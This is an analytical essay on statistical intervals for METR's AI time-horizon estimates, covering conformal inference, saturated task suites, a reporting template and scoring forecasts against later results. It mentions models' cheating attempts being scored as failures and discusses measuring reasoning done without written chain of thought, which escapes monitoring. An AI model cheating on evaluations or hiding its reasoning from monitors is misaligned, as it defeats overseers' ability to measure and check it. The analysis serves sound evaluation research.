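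That reply is right in principle, because errors that both models share cancel in the difference. Suppose two models are one doubling apart and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. The difference is 1.4 times its standard error if the errors are independent, but 3.2 times if their correlation is 0.8. The correlation in METR's data may well be lower, since Kwa expects comparisons to narrow the error bars only a little. METR hasn't published intervals for the differences, which would show how much of the error cancels.

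The same interval can therefore be too narrow for a claim about a model's true horizon and too wide for a claim that one model beats another. Widening it to support the first claim makes it even less suitable for the second. An evaluator should publish one interval for the horizon, including the judged bias, and another for the difference from the previous best model.

### Adaptive conformal inference

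If intervals keep missing, the obvious response is to widen them until they stop. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, does this automatically. Ordinary conformal inference sets the width of a new interval from the sizes of past prediction errors: a 95% interval is wide enough to have covered about 95% of them. The adaptive version changes the level after every result:

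αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.05, and αₜ is the rate used to construct the interval at step t. The term errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With α and γ both at 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0475, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.0025. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the next interval is infinite.

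The guarantee holds for any sequence of results, however the bias drifts. After T steps, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting value of 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the miss rate over T results is guaranteed to be within 20/T of the target. The METR note fits curves for 20 models on version 1.1. With 20 results, the bound is 100 percentage points, which any miss rate would satisfy. Bringing it down to five points takes 400 results. The update log on METR's results page lists a little over 20 models in 14 months, and at that rate METR would need about 20 years to reach 400.

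Faster adjustment doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.5, coverage is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the target after 58 results, but a single miss makes the next interval infinite, and it stays infinite until the evaluator has had 18 hits in a row. Past errors are also too few to set the width, since a finite 95% conformal interval requires at least 19, and METR's seven repeated models support a level of at most 87.5%.

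Even with thousands of releases, the method would need someone to observe whether each interval contained the model's true capability. An evaluator observes only the next measurement, so the method can calibrate predictions of future results but not intervals for true capability. If all the runs overstate capability by one doubling, every prediction could be accurate and the recalibrated intervals would still be wrong. The method is more useful when feedback is frequent, for example when predicting whether a model will succeed at each of hundreds of tasks before running them.

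### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. To estimate a 50% horizon, an evaluator needs tasks the model mostly solves and tasks it mostly fails. As Lee explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit on its horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* reports that it succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% of tasks of about 16 minutes to an hour, so the easiest tasks add almost no information about where the rate falls to 50%.

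The bootstrap turns this shortage into a long upper tail. In a hypothetical case, a model fails only the very long tasks, which belong to two of METR's 79 task families. When 79 families are drawn with replacement, 13% of resamples leave out both. In those resamples, the model appears to have passed everything, and the fitted horizon can become enormous. The upper end of a 95% interval falls among these extreme values because only 2.5% of resamples lie above it. The share of resamples without any failures is 4.7% with three failed families and 1.6% with four, so the model has to fail at least four families before data, rather than the shape of the curve, start to determine the upper end.

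The lower end is much more stable because dozens of families of shorter tasks support it. Adding long tasks brings the upper end closer to the estimate. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But longer tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would also have to find programmers willing to take weeks away from their jobs.

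An evaluator also needs to account for a lopsided interval when combining it with other evidence. The Particle Data Group uses the lower error if the combined value lies well below the measurement, the upper error if it lies well above, and a gradual mixture in between. For Opus 4.6, the lower error is about 0.6 doublings and the upper error about 1.25. Combining the measurement with the earlier benchmark-based prior of 8.7 hours then gives 9.7 hours, with 66% of the weight on the prior. Using the same error on both sides would give 9.4 hours, with 77% of the weight on the prior.

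The upper end of the interval tells readers little when the benchmark has too few tasks as long as the model's estimated horizon. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published a horizon of "at least 16 hours". According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the 95% interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours.

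By "at least 16 hours", METR means that its best estimate falls in the range where it doesn't trust the exact value. The phrase is easy to misread as a confidence bound, but the lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours, almost one doubling below 16, so the horizon could plausibly be under 16 hours. It would be clearer to write "best estimate above 16 hours, 97.5% lower bound 8.5 hours".

An evaluator should drop the upper end when it exceeds the longest task in the suite, because the number then comes from extending the curve past the data. By this rule, the 66-hour upper end for Opus 4.6 should also have been dropped, since METR has no tasks over 30 hours. The evaluator should also drop the best estimate when it lies beyond the range that the tasks cover adequately, or when removing one task changes it by a large factor. According to Joel Becker, a single task could move Opus 4.6's estimate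 by about six hours, so there was already a fairly strong case for publishing only a lower bound for that model. LawrenceC describes its real horizon as "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with this suite.

Lower bounds also need an allowance for bias. For Opus 4.6, correcting for noise in the human times by −0.5 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.34, reduces the lower end from 5.3 hours to about 3.3. Even a corrected lower bound can't show that a model is below a danger threshold, only that it has passed one, so a company that needs to show a model is below the threshold has to find harder tasks or a different kind of evidence.

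Anyone fitting a trend should enter such a result as "16 hours or more", using a method for censored data, rather than as a point at 16. They shouldn't average bounds either. The Particle Data Group normally quotes the strongest limit and almost never combines limits. But picking the strongest of several lower bounds favours the luckiest run, so an evaluator with several runs should choose the best-designed one before seeing the results.

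### A reporting template

The template keeps each kind of error separate, so readers can include only those that matter for their question. The example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR measured on its first suite but did not include in its January 2026 re-estimates. The target is population performance, and human times are defined as in the earlier specification.

| Item | Entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
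|---|---|
| Measured result | 122 minutes on the first suite |
| Sampling error | 0.53 doublings, 95% interval 59 to 252 minutes |
| Conversion | Straight line through seven repeated models, giving 148 minutes on version 1.1 |
| Sampling error after conversion | 0.67 doublings, because the slope of 1.26 stretches it |
| Link error | 0.17 doublings for the line, or 0.41 including the scatter of individual models |
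| Judged bias | Correction of +0.2 doublings, standard deviation 0.52 |
| Full result | 170 minutes, 95% interval 47 minutes to 10 hours |
| Upper end | Keep, since it is below 16 hours |
| Comparison with another model in the same run | Publish an interval for the difference on the first suite, without link error or shared bias |
| Other scoring rules | Share of cheating attempts, and the result if they count as successes |

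The judged bias needs its own list, with a reason for each line. These values are illustrative:

| Source | Correction | Standard deviation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on steep curves | −0.1 | 0.1 | METR's fix lowered Opus 4.5 by about 0.12 |
| Failed human attempts | +0.3 | 0.2 | ErnestScribbler's adjustment is 0.36 to 0.56, but Kwa notes that many people failed for irrelevant reasons |
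| Noise in human times | 0 | 0.15 | METR found little effect on models before Opus 4.5 |
| Choice of tasks | 0 | 0.4 | Judgement |
| Faults not yet found | 0 | 0.2 | Size of past revisions |

The corrections are summed, and the standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. On the version 1.1 scale, sampling error alone gives an interval of 59 to 369 minutes. Adding link error widens it to 51 to 430 minutes, and adding the judged bias gives the final interval. This final interval is slightly too wide because part of the scatter around the conversion line is sampling error, which is already counted.

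Sampling error is still the largest part of the total here, and more tasks would reduce it. A reader who disagrees with an allowance set by judgment can replace it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible when an evaluator publishes only one wide interval. The evaluator should date the list of allowances and leave it unchanged when later results arrive, because an allowance revised after a result falls outside the interval can't count as a prediction. Estimates should be no more precise than their errors justify. If the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, the evaluator should report "12 hours" rather than "11 hours 59 minutes".

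## Checking reported intervals against later results

An evaluator who has published a 95% interval can check it against later results. Such checks easily go wrong, because anyone who already knows a result can find a reason to count it or leave it out. The evaluator can prevent most of this by deciding which results will count before seeing them.

### Designing the test

1. Freeze the estimate. Save the number, the interval, its confidence level, the date, the version of the task suite and the definition of the quantity. Later corrections go in a separate entry and don't overwrite the first.
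2. Name the result that will judge it. An example is "METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on a new suite, with cheating counted as failure, published before the end of 2027". Say also what happens if the developer withdraws the model or the new result is only a lower bound.
3. Convert the interval into a prediction interval, which allows for the later result's own sampling error, the tasks the two runs share, and the expected drift and link error. Without this step, a sound method would look faulty. About 17% of unbiased repeats on fresh tasks fall outside an ordinary 95% interval, nearly as many as if the interval's true coverage were 80%.
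4. Keep every case on the list, including those that never get a later result.

The fourth step matters because evaluators choose what to measure again. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026. According to its results page, METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. This policy is sensible, but it tends to exclude the cases that are hardest to measure, where intervals are most likely to be wrong.

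The list also has to separate three kinds of later result. A recalculation applies new analysis code to the same attempts, so it can't show whether the interval was wide enough to account for which tasks were sampled. A re-measurement makes new attempts with the same model. The model's capability is fixed, so if results miss their intervals more often than chance would explain, the measurement drifted or the intervals were too narrow. A forecast concerns a model that didn't exist yet, so it can also miss because progress was faster or slower than expected. If an evaluator pools forecasts with re-measurements, misses caused by unexpected progress will look like measurement errors.

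### Scoring the intervals

Coverage, the simplest score, is the fraction of later results that fall inside their intervals. On its own, it rewards very wide intervals, since an interval from one second to one century would always contain the result.

The interval score penalises width as well as misses. For an interval from l to u with a target miss rate α, and a later result x, it is:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

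The last term is zero if x is inside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so missing by a tenth of a doubling adds as much to the score as widening the interval by four doublings. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles they actually believe, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating their uncertainty.

METR's published interval for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, which is 2.01 doublings wide. The later value of 3.6 minutes is 0.15 doublings below the lower end, so the score is 2.01 + 40 × 0.15, or about 8.1. If the later value had fallen inside the interval, the score would have been 2.01.

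The table shows the same calculation for the seven models for which METR published both old and new estimates when it introduced version 1.1. Each prediction interval is centred on the model's old estimate and uses the new run's actual sampling error, which an evaluator setting up a real test would have to guess.

| Interval | New values inside | Average width in doublings | Average score | Average score without the November 2023 GPT-4 |
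|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 95% interval | 6 of 7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Prediction interval, errors independent | 7 of 7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Prediction interval, errors correlated at 0.7 | 6 of 7 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The narrowest intervals rank last with GPT-4 included and first without it. A ranking that depends on one model isn't worth much, and when interval scores come from only a handful of cases, a single case will often change the ranking.

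Intervals can also have perfect coverage while the estimates are all wrong in the same direction. If ten later results all fall inside their intervals but above the old estimates, something has shifted, because ten independent errors would all fall on the same side by chance only 0.2% of the time. For n results, the probability is 2 × (½)ⁿ. It drops below 5% with only six results, so this check needs far fewer cases than checking coverage does.

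Of METR's seven new values, five are higher and two are lower. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time, so it doesn't suggest a general shift. But the five increases are for the five strongest models, and counting increases and decreases misses drift that depends on capability. An evaluator who suspects such drift should divide the models into strong and weak groups before looking at the results.

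All seven models were also tested on the same new tasks, so one update counts in the sign check as closer to one case than to seven.

### How many cases it takes

Six of the seven intervals (86%) contained the later result, which looks a little low for 95% intervals. But even if the seven cases are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 42% to 99.6%. Exactly one miss in seven would happen 26% of the time if the true coverage were 95%, and 37% of the time if it were 80%, so the result is only 1.4 times as likely under 80% coverage as under 95%.

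Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish 95% coverage from 80%, with at most a 5% chance of condemning intervals that are fine:

| Chance of detecting 80% coverage | Independent re-measurements needed | Conclude that coverage is too low after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 | 4 or more misses |
| 95% | 50 | 6 or more misses |

Distinguishing 95% from 90% takes around 170 cases for an 80% chance of detection. These numbers apply to prediction intervals.

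Shared tasks and drift further increase the number of models needed. If misses within one update have a correlation of 0.3, seven models provide as much information as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.3), or 2.5, independent ones. The evaluator would need about eleven updates like METR's. METR introduced two new suites in 2026, and at that rate eleven updates would take more than five years.

Checking how often later results fall inside METR's intervals won't show any time soon whether those intervals are well calibrated. The money would be better spent retesting a few models each time the procedure changes and measuring how far their estimates shift. The size of a shift, such as 0.6 doublings, gives more information than whether a result fell inside an interval.

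### METR's revisions of its own figures

Claude Opus 4.5 has one of the longer records:

| Date | What changed | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First estimate | 289 minutes |
| January 2026 | New suite and platform | 320 minutes |
| March 2026 | Correction to the curve fitting | About 294 minutes |

All three estimates lie well inside the first interval, which ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, and they differ by at most 0.15 doublings. This agreement supports the interval much less than it appears to, because the January run reused most of the tasks and the March figure reused all the January attempts. A first interval half as wide would also have contained all three estimates.

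The March correction also lowered the estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The three downward revisions have one cause, so they count as one error in a record of METR's accuracy, rather than as a pattern.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave the model's first 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR later found that reasonable alternative curves can double such figures, so anyone who wants to settle a forecast with an 80% horizon has to specify the curve.

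Retesting a model against the same human task times can't reveal a systematic error in those times. In a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler let the times vary within their uncertainty, and the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. If the published intervals were otherwise right, their true coverage would be about 91%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) in either direction.

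The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, so a published growth trend is easier to test than a published level. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

### The update of 20 November 2026

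METR's November update is a harder test than January's because it covers the range where the old suite failed. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities in their title as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

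Only models that METR had already measured on version 1.1 can be used to check the old intervals. This excludes Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, because METR's results page listed no horizon for them. The table gives the range of new values that would be consistent with the old one, assuming a sampling error of half a doubling in the new run and drift between the suites with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

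| Model | Version 1.1 estimate | 95% range for a new value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 to 17 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.4 to 85 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 3.2 to 55 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | Above about 5 hours |

The count of six out of seven comes from January's pairs and doesn't include any November values. Later results can be checked against the ranges reported for the November values. Those ranges were calculated as if the sampling errors were independent, so they are too wide if the new suite keeps many of the old tasks.

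The estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon could fall by more than two-thirds or rise sevenfold and still stay within the old interval. A new estimate inside that range would therefore be very weak evidence that the interval was accurate.

The direction of the changes is more informative. METR's corrections for noise in the human times lower the strongest models' horizons by about half a doubling, which implies a horizon of roughly eight hours for Opus 4.6. If the corrections are right and the new suite has more accurate human times for its long tasks, the strongest models' horizons should fall and the weaker models' should hardly change. A rise for Opus 4.6 would be evidence against the corrections, although it would be well inside the old interval.

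Longer tasks should also help with models at the old ceiling, such as Mythos Preview, because a new run can give the interval an upper end if the model fails enough of the tasks. In a coverage count, the evaluator should score METR's best estimate of "at least 16 hours" separately from its interval. A later figure of 12 hours would contradict the best estimate but still fall within the interval, whose lower end was 8.5 hours.

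The new suite's open-ended tasks belong to a different population from the self-contained software tasks of version 1.1, so a horizon that includes them measures something different. A fair test would re-estimate the old models' horizons using only tasks of the original kind. Even then, the lengths of the longest tasks may be uncertain. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, long tasks in version 1.1 were more likely than short ones to have a guessed human time. If the new long tasks have the same problem, the new estimate isn't a reliable check on the old one, because an error in either could cause a disagreement.

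### Why forecasts miss

When a new model's result falls outside the forecast range, the bias may have drifted, the pace of progress may have changed, or the forecaster may have given too narrow a range. Evaluators can check for drift by rerunning an old model under the new procedure and seeing whether its score moves. A change in the pace of progress should also appear in measures with different biases. An overconfident forecaster will miss too often on many questions, in both directions.

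People write about forecasts mainly when the forecasts turn out wrong, so the cases below can't show how often forecasters are right. The cases are still useful for comparing the explanations.

**The 2021 benchmark forecasts.** Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best published scores on four benchmarks for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
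|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images (resisting attempts to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result was far above anything the forecasters had thought likely, and close to what they expected for 2025. The questions hadn't changed, so easier tasks can't explain the high score, but elicitation explains part of it. Google's Minerva model got 50.3% by producing many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one. With a single answer, it got 33.6%. On a log-odds scale, the single-answer score accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the forecast and the result, and the voting accounts for the rest.

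Faster progress was therefore the main cause, but the forecasters' range was also much too narrow. One year of results in a new field gave them little basis for ruling out a jump. Progress on resistance to altered images, however, was slower than forecast.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters who expected growth to accelerate, contains the clearest examples of forecasts that proved too high. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave the model's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of the year. In December, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, 3.2 doublings short of four hours.

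Measurement bias could account for about one of those doublings, given how much METR's alternative curves raise 80% horizons. It is too small to explain the other two, so growth was slower than the forecast curve implied. This result depends heavily on the success rate, though. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the same curve would have looked slightly too low if read as a forecast of the 50% horizon.

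Another comment in the thread compared the scenario's forecast with results on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real projects. The scenario had the best score rising from about 64% to 85% by the end of August. The actual best score was 75%, so it had risen by about half the expected amount. If faulty tests were rejecting correct solutions, that score would understate progress. Reading the failed attempts could show whether this had happened.

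Naam also thinks AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's chart are too high, but he judges them by real work inside companies rather than by benchmark results.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied a bit less than 20 hours, but her forecast was higher because recent growth might have been faster. By 5 March, after METR had measured a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, she considered the forecast much too conservative.

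The case for Cotra's change of mind starts from the estimate of 12 hours in early February. From there, even METR's updated long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, gives 38 hours by the end of December, and the 131-day trend gives 68. But METR's noise-corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes. Starting from that figure, the 196-day trend gives 24 hours, which was her original median, and the 131-day trend gives 43. Whether she was too conservative therefore depends heavily on the bias of a single measurement, and she warned against taking the 12 hours literally. Lee also thought it unclear in April whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

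Her range was probably too narrow regardless of how fast AI progressed. It spanned 1.4 doublings and should contain the result 60% of the time. METR's interval for the best model in January implied a standard error of 0.9 doublings. With an error that size, a 60% range for the measured value would need to span 1.5 doublings even if she had known the model's true horizon exactly.

The question is also hard to settle on the old suite, because her median is above the 16 hours that METR considers measurable. If the June outcome had depended on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, her forecast would have been too high if cheating counted as failure (11.3 hours) and too low if cheating attempts were discarded (71 hours). Her interval score would have been 3.5 or 5.6, compared with 1.4 for any value inside her interval. To separate the explanations, METR would need to test Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the same run on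 a suite with enough long tasks. If the gap between them shrinks from 1.3 doublings to well under one, much of the surprise was measurement error.

*METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 110 days), compared with about threefold a year (doubling about every 230 days) before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow back towards the earlier rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

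Nobody can score this forecast until the end of 2027, and it lacks a threshold. A reasonable threshold would be a doubling time above 160 days, the midpoint of the two doubling times on a log scale, for models released in the second half of 2027. Scoring it also requires a task suite that isn't saturated. When models reach the suite's ceiling, measured growth slows or becomes meaningless, and the forecast could appear correct because METR had run out of hard tasks.

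The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, first estimated that the length of the cyber-security tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. It then revised this to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend as well. The two rates are 1.5 and 2.6 doublings a year, so forecasts based on them differ by about half a doubling after six months and a full doubling after a year.

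Faster progress is a more likely explanation than bad luck for two errors in the same direction, especially as Epoch AI found that other measures began accelerating around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Some cyber-security tasks are easy to check, since an attack either works or doesn't, so progress on them may have sped up more than on most tasks.

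Drift could still have contributed. If the later tests gave models larger token budgets or better tools, and the earlier models' results were not updated, the trend would steepen without any extra progress. Rerunning two or three of the older models under the current conditions would measure this effect directly. The revision from 8 to 4.7 months should also be recorded as a miss for the first estimate, because an evaluator who scored only the latest trend would always look better than forecasters who had to commit to a prediction.

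### Seven minutes by 2028

A saturated benchmark suite can make it much harder to judge whether a forecast was right, as a forecast about reasoning without written steps shows. The *Think Fast* study measured how long a task models can do when they must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning (chain of thought). This matters for safety because people can monitor written reasoning but not reasoning inside the model. Using data up to April 2026, the study's median prediction was that the 50% horizon for such answers, the task length at which models succeed half the time, could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

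In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that OpenAI's new model had a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same suite, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. If these estimates are right, Astra exceeded the forecast for 2028 by 1.1 to 2.5 doublings, more than a year early.

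Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in the suite, which left too few failures on long tasks to locate its limit. The estimate depends on how the analysis handles this. The table uses the 31 benchmarks with short answers:

| Treatment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they are | 2.5 hours from the fit, 7.2 hours as the bootstrap median |
| Leave out the saturated benchmarks | 9.2 minutes |
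| Add three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours that Astra always fails | 43 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 19 minutes from the fit, 23 minutes as the bootstrap median |

The headline estimate relies on imaginary benchmarks that Astra is assumed to fail. One reader objected that the logistic curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict these failures, so the assumption must rest on other evidence. The reply was that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, and that a horizon of many hours without written reasoning would be very surprising. This is a fair argument, but it means the imaginary failures are a prior presented as benchmark results. Varying their number and length moves the median from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, so the final range of eight minutes to an hour understates the uncertainty.

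Still, Astra's horizon very probably exceeded seven minutes. Every treatment in the table gives a higher figure, including the one that leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra did best. Only the median over the 16 benchmarks with usable horizons of their own is lower, at two to three minutes. That median also excludes the saturated benchmarks, and it gives a sudoku set as much weight as a large set of mathematics problems.

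Most of the improvement over the previous model looks real. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its scores were an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. These gains, which don't depend on fitting a curve, include a rise from 28% to 92% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics.

The procedure did change, though. Astra got a new prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, and it had one attempt per question where earlier models had eight. Small changes can matter on this suite. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points. Running GPT-5.5 with Astra's prompt would show how much of the gain came from the new prompt.

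The starting point was uncertain too. GPT-5.5's horizon was estimated at three minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so models may already have passed seven minutes when the study predicted they would reach it by 2028. Faster progress probably explains most of the miss, but an interval spanning about six doublings gave little basis for predicting a precise date.

### A forecast worth freezing now

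METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a proper check against later results. The best score on Anthropic's capability index will rise by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027 if the index keeps rising at its recent rate, or by about 15 if it returns to its rate from before October 2025. This 14-point gap is large enough that one year's results should distinguish the two fairly well.

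Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but has no confidence in that conclusion. A forecaster could make this testable by giving a range for the gain, such as 18 to 40 points with 80% confidence, and applying the interval score, which would multiply the distance of any miss by 2/α = 10.

Because METR relied partly on unreleased models and redacted evidence, outsiders can verify the answer to a forecasting question only if it covers released models. Both scores being compared should come from a single fit of the index made in October 2027, and at least two older models should be rerun on any benchmarks Anthropic has added. If the older models' scores rise under the new procedure, the forecaster can subtract the increase before deciding whether progress continued.
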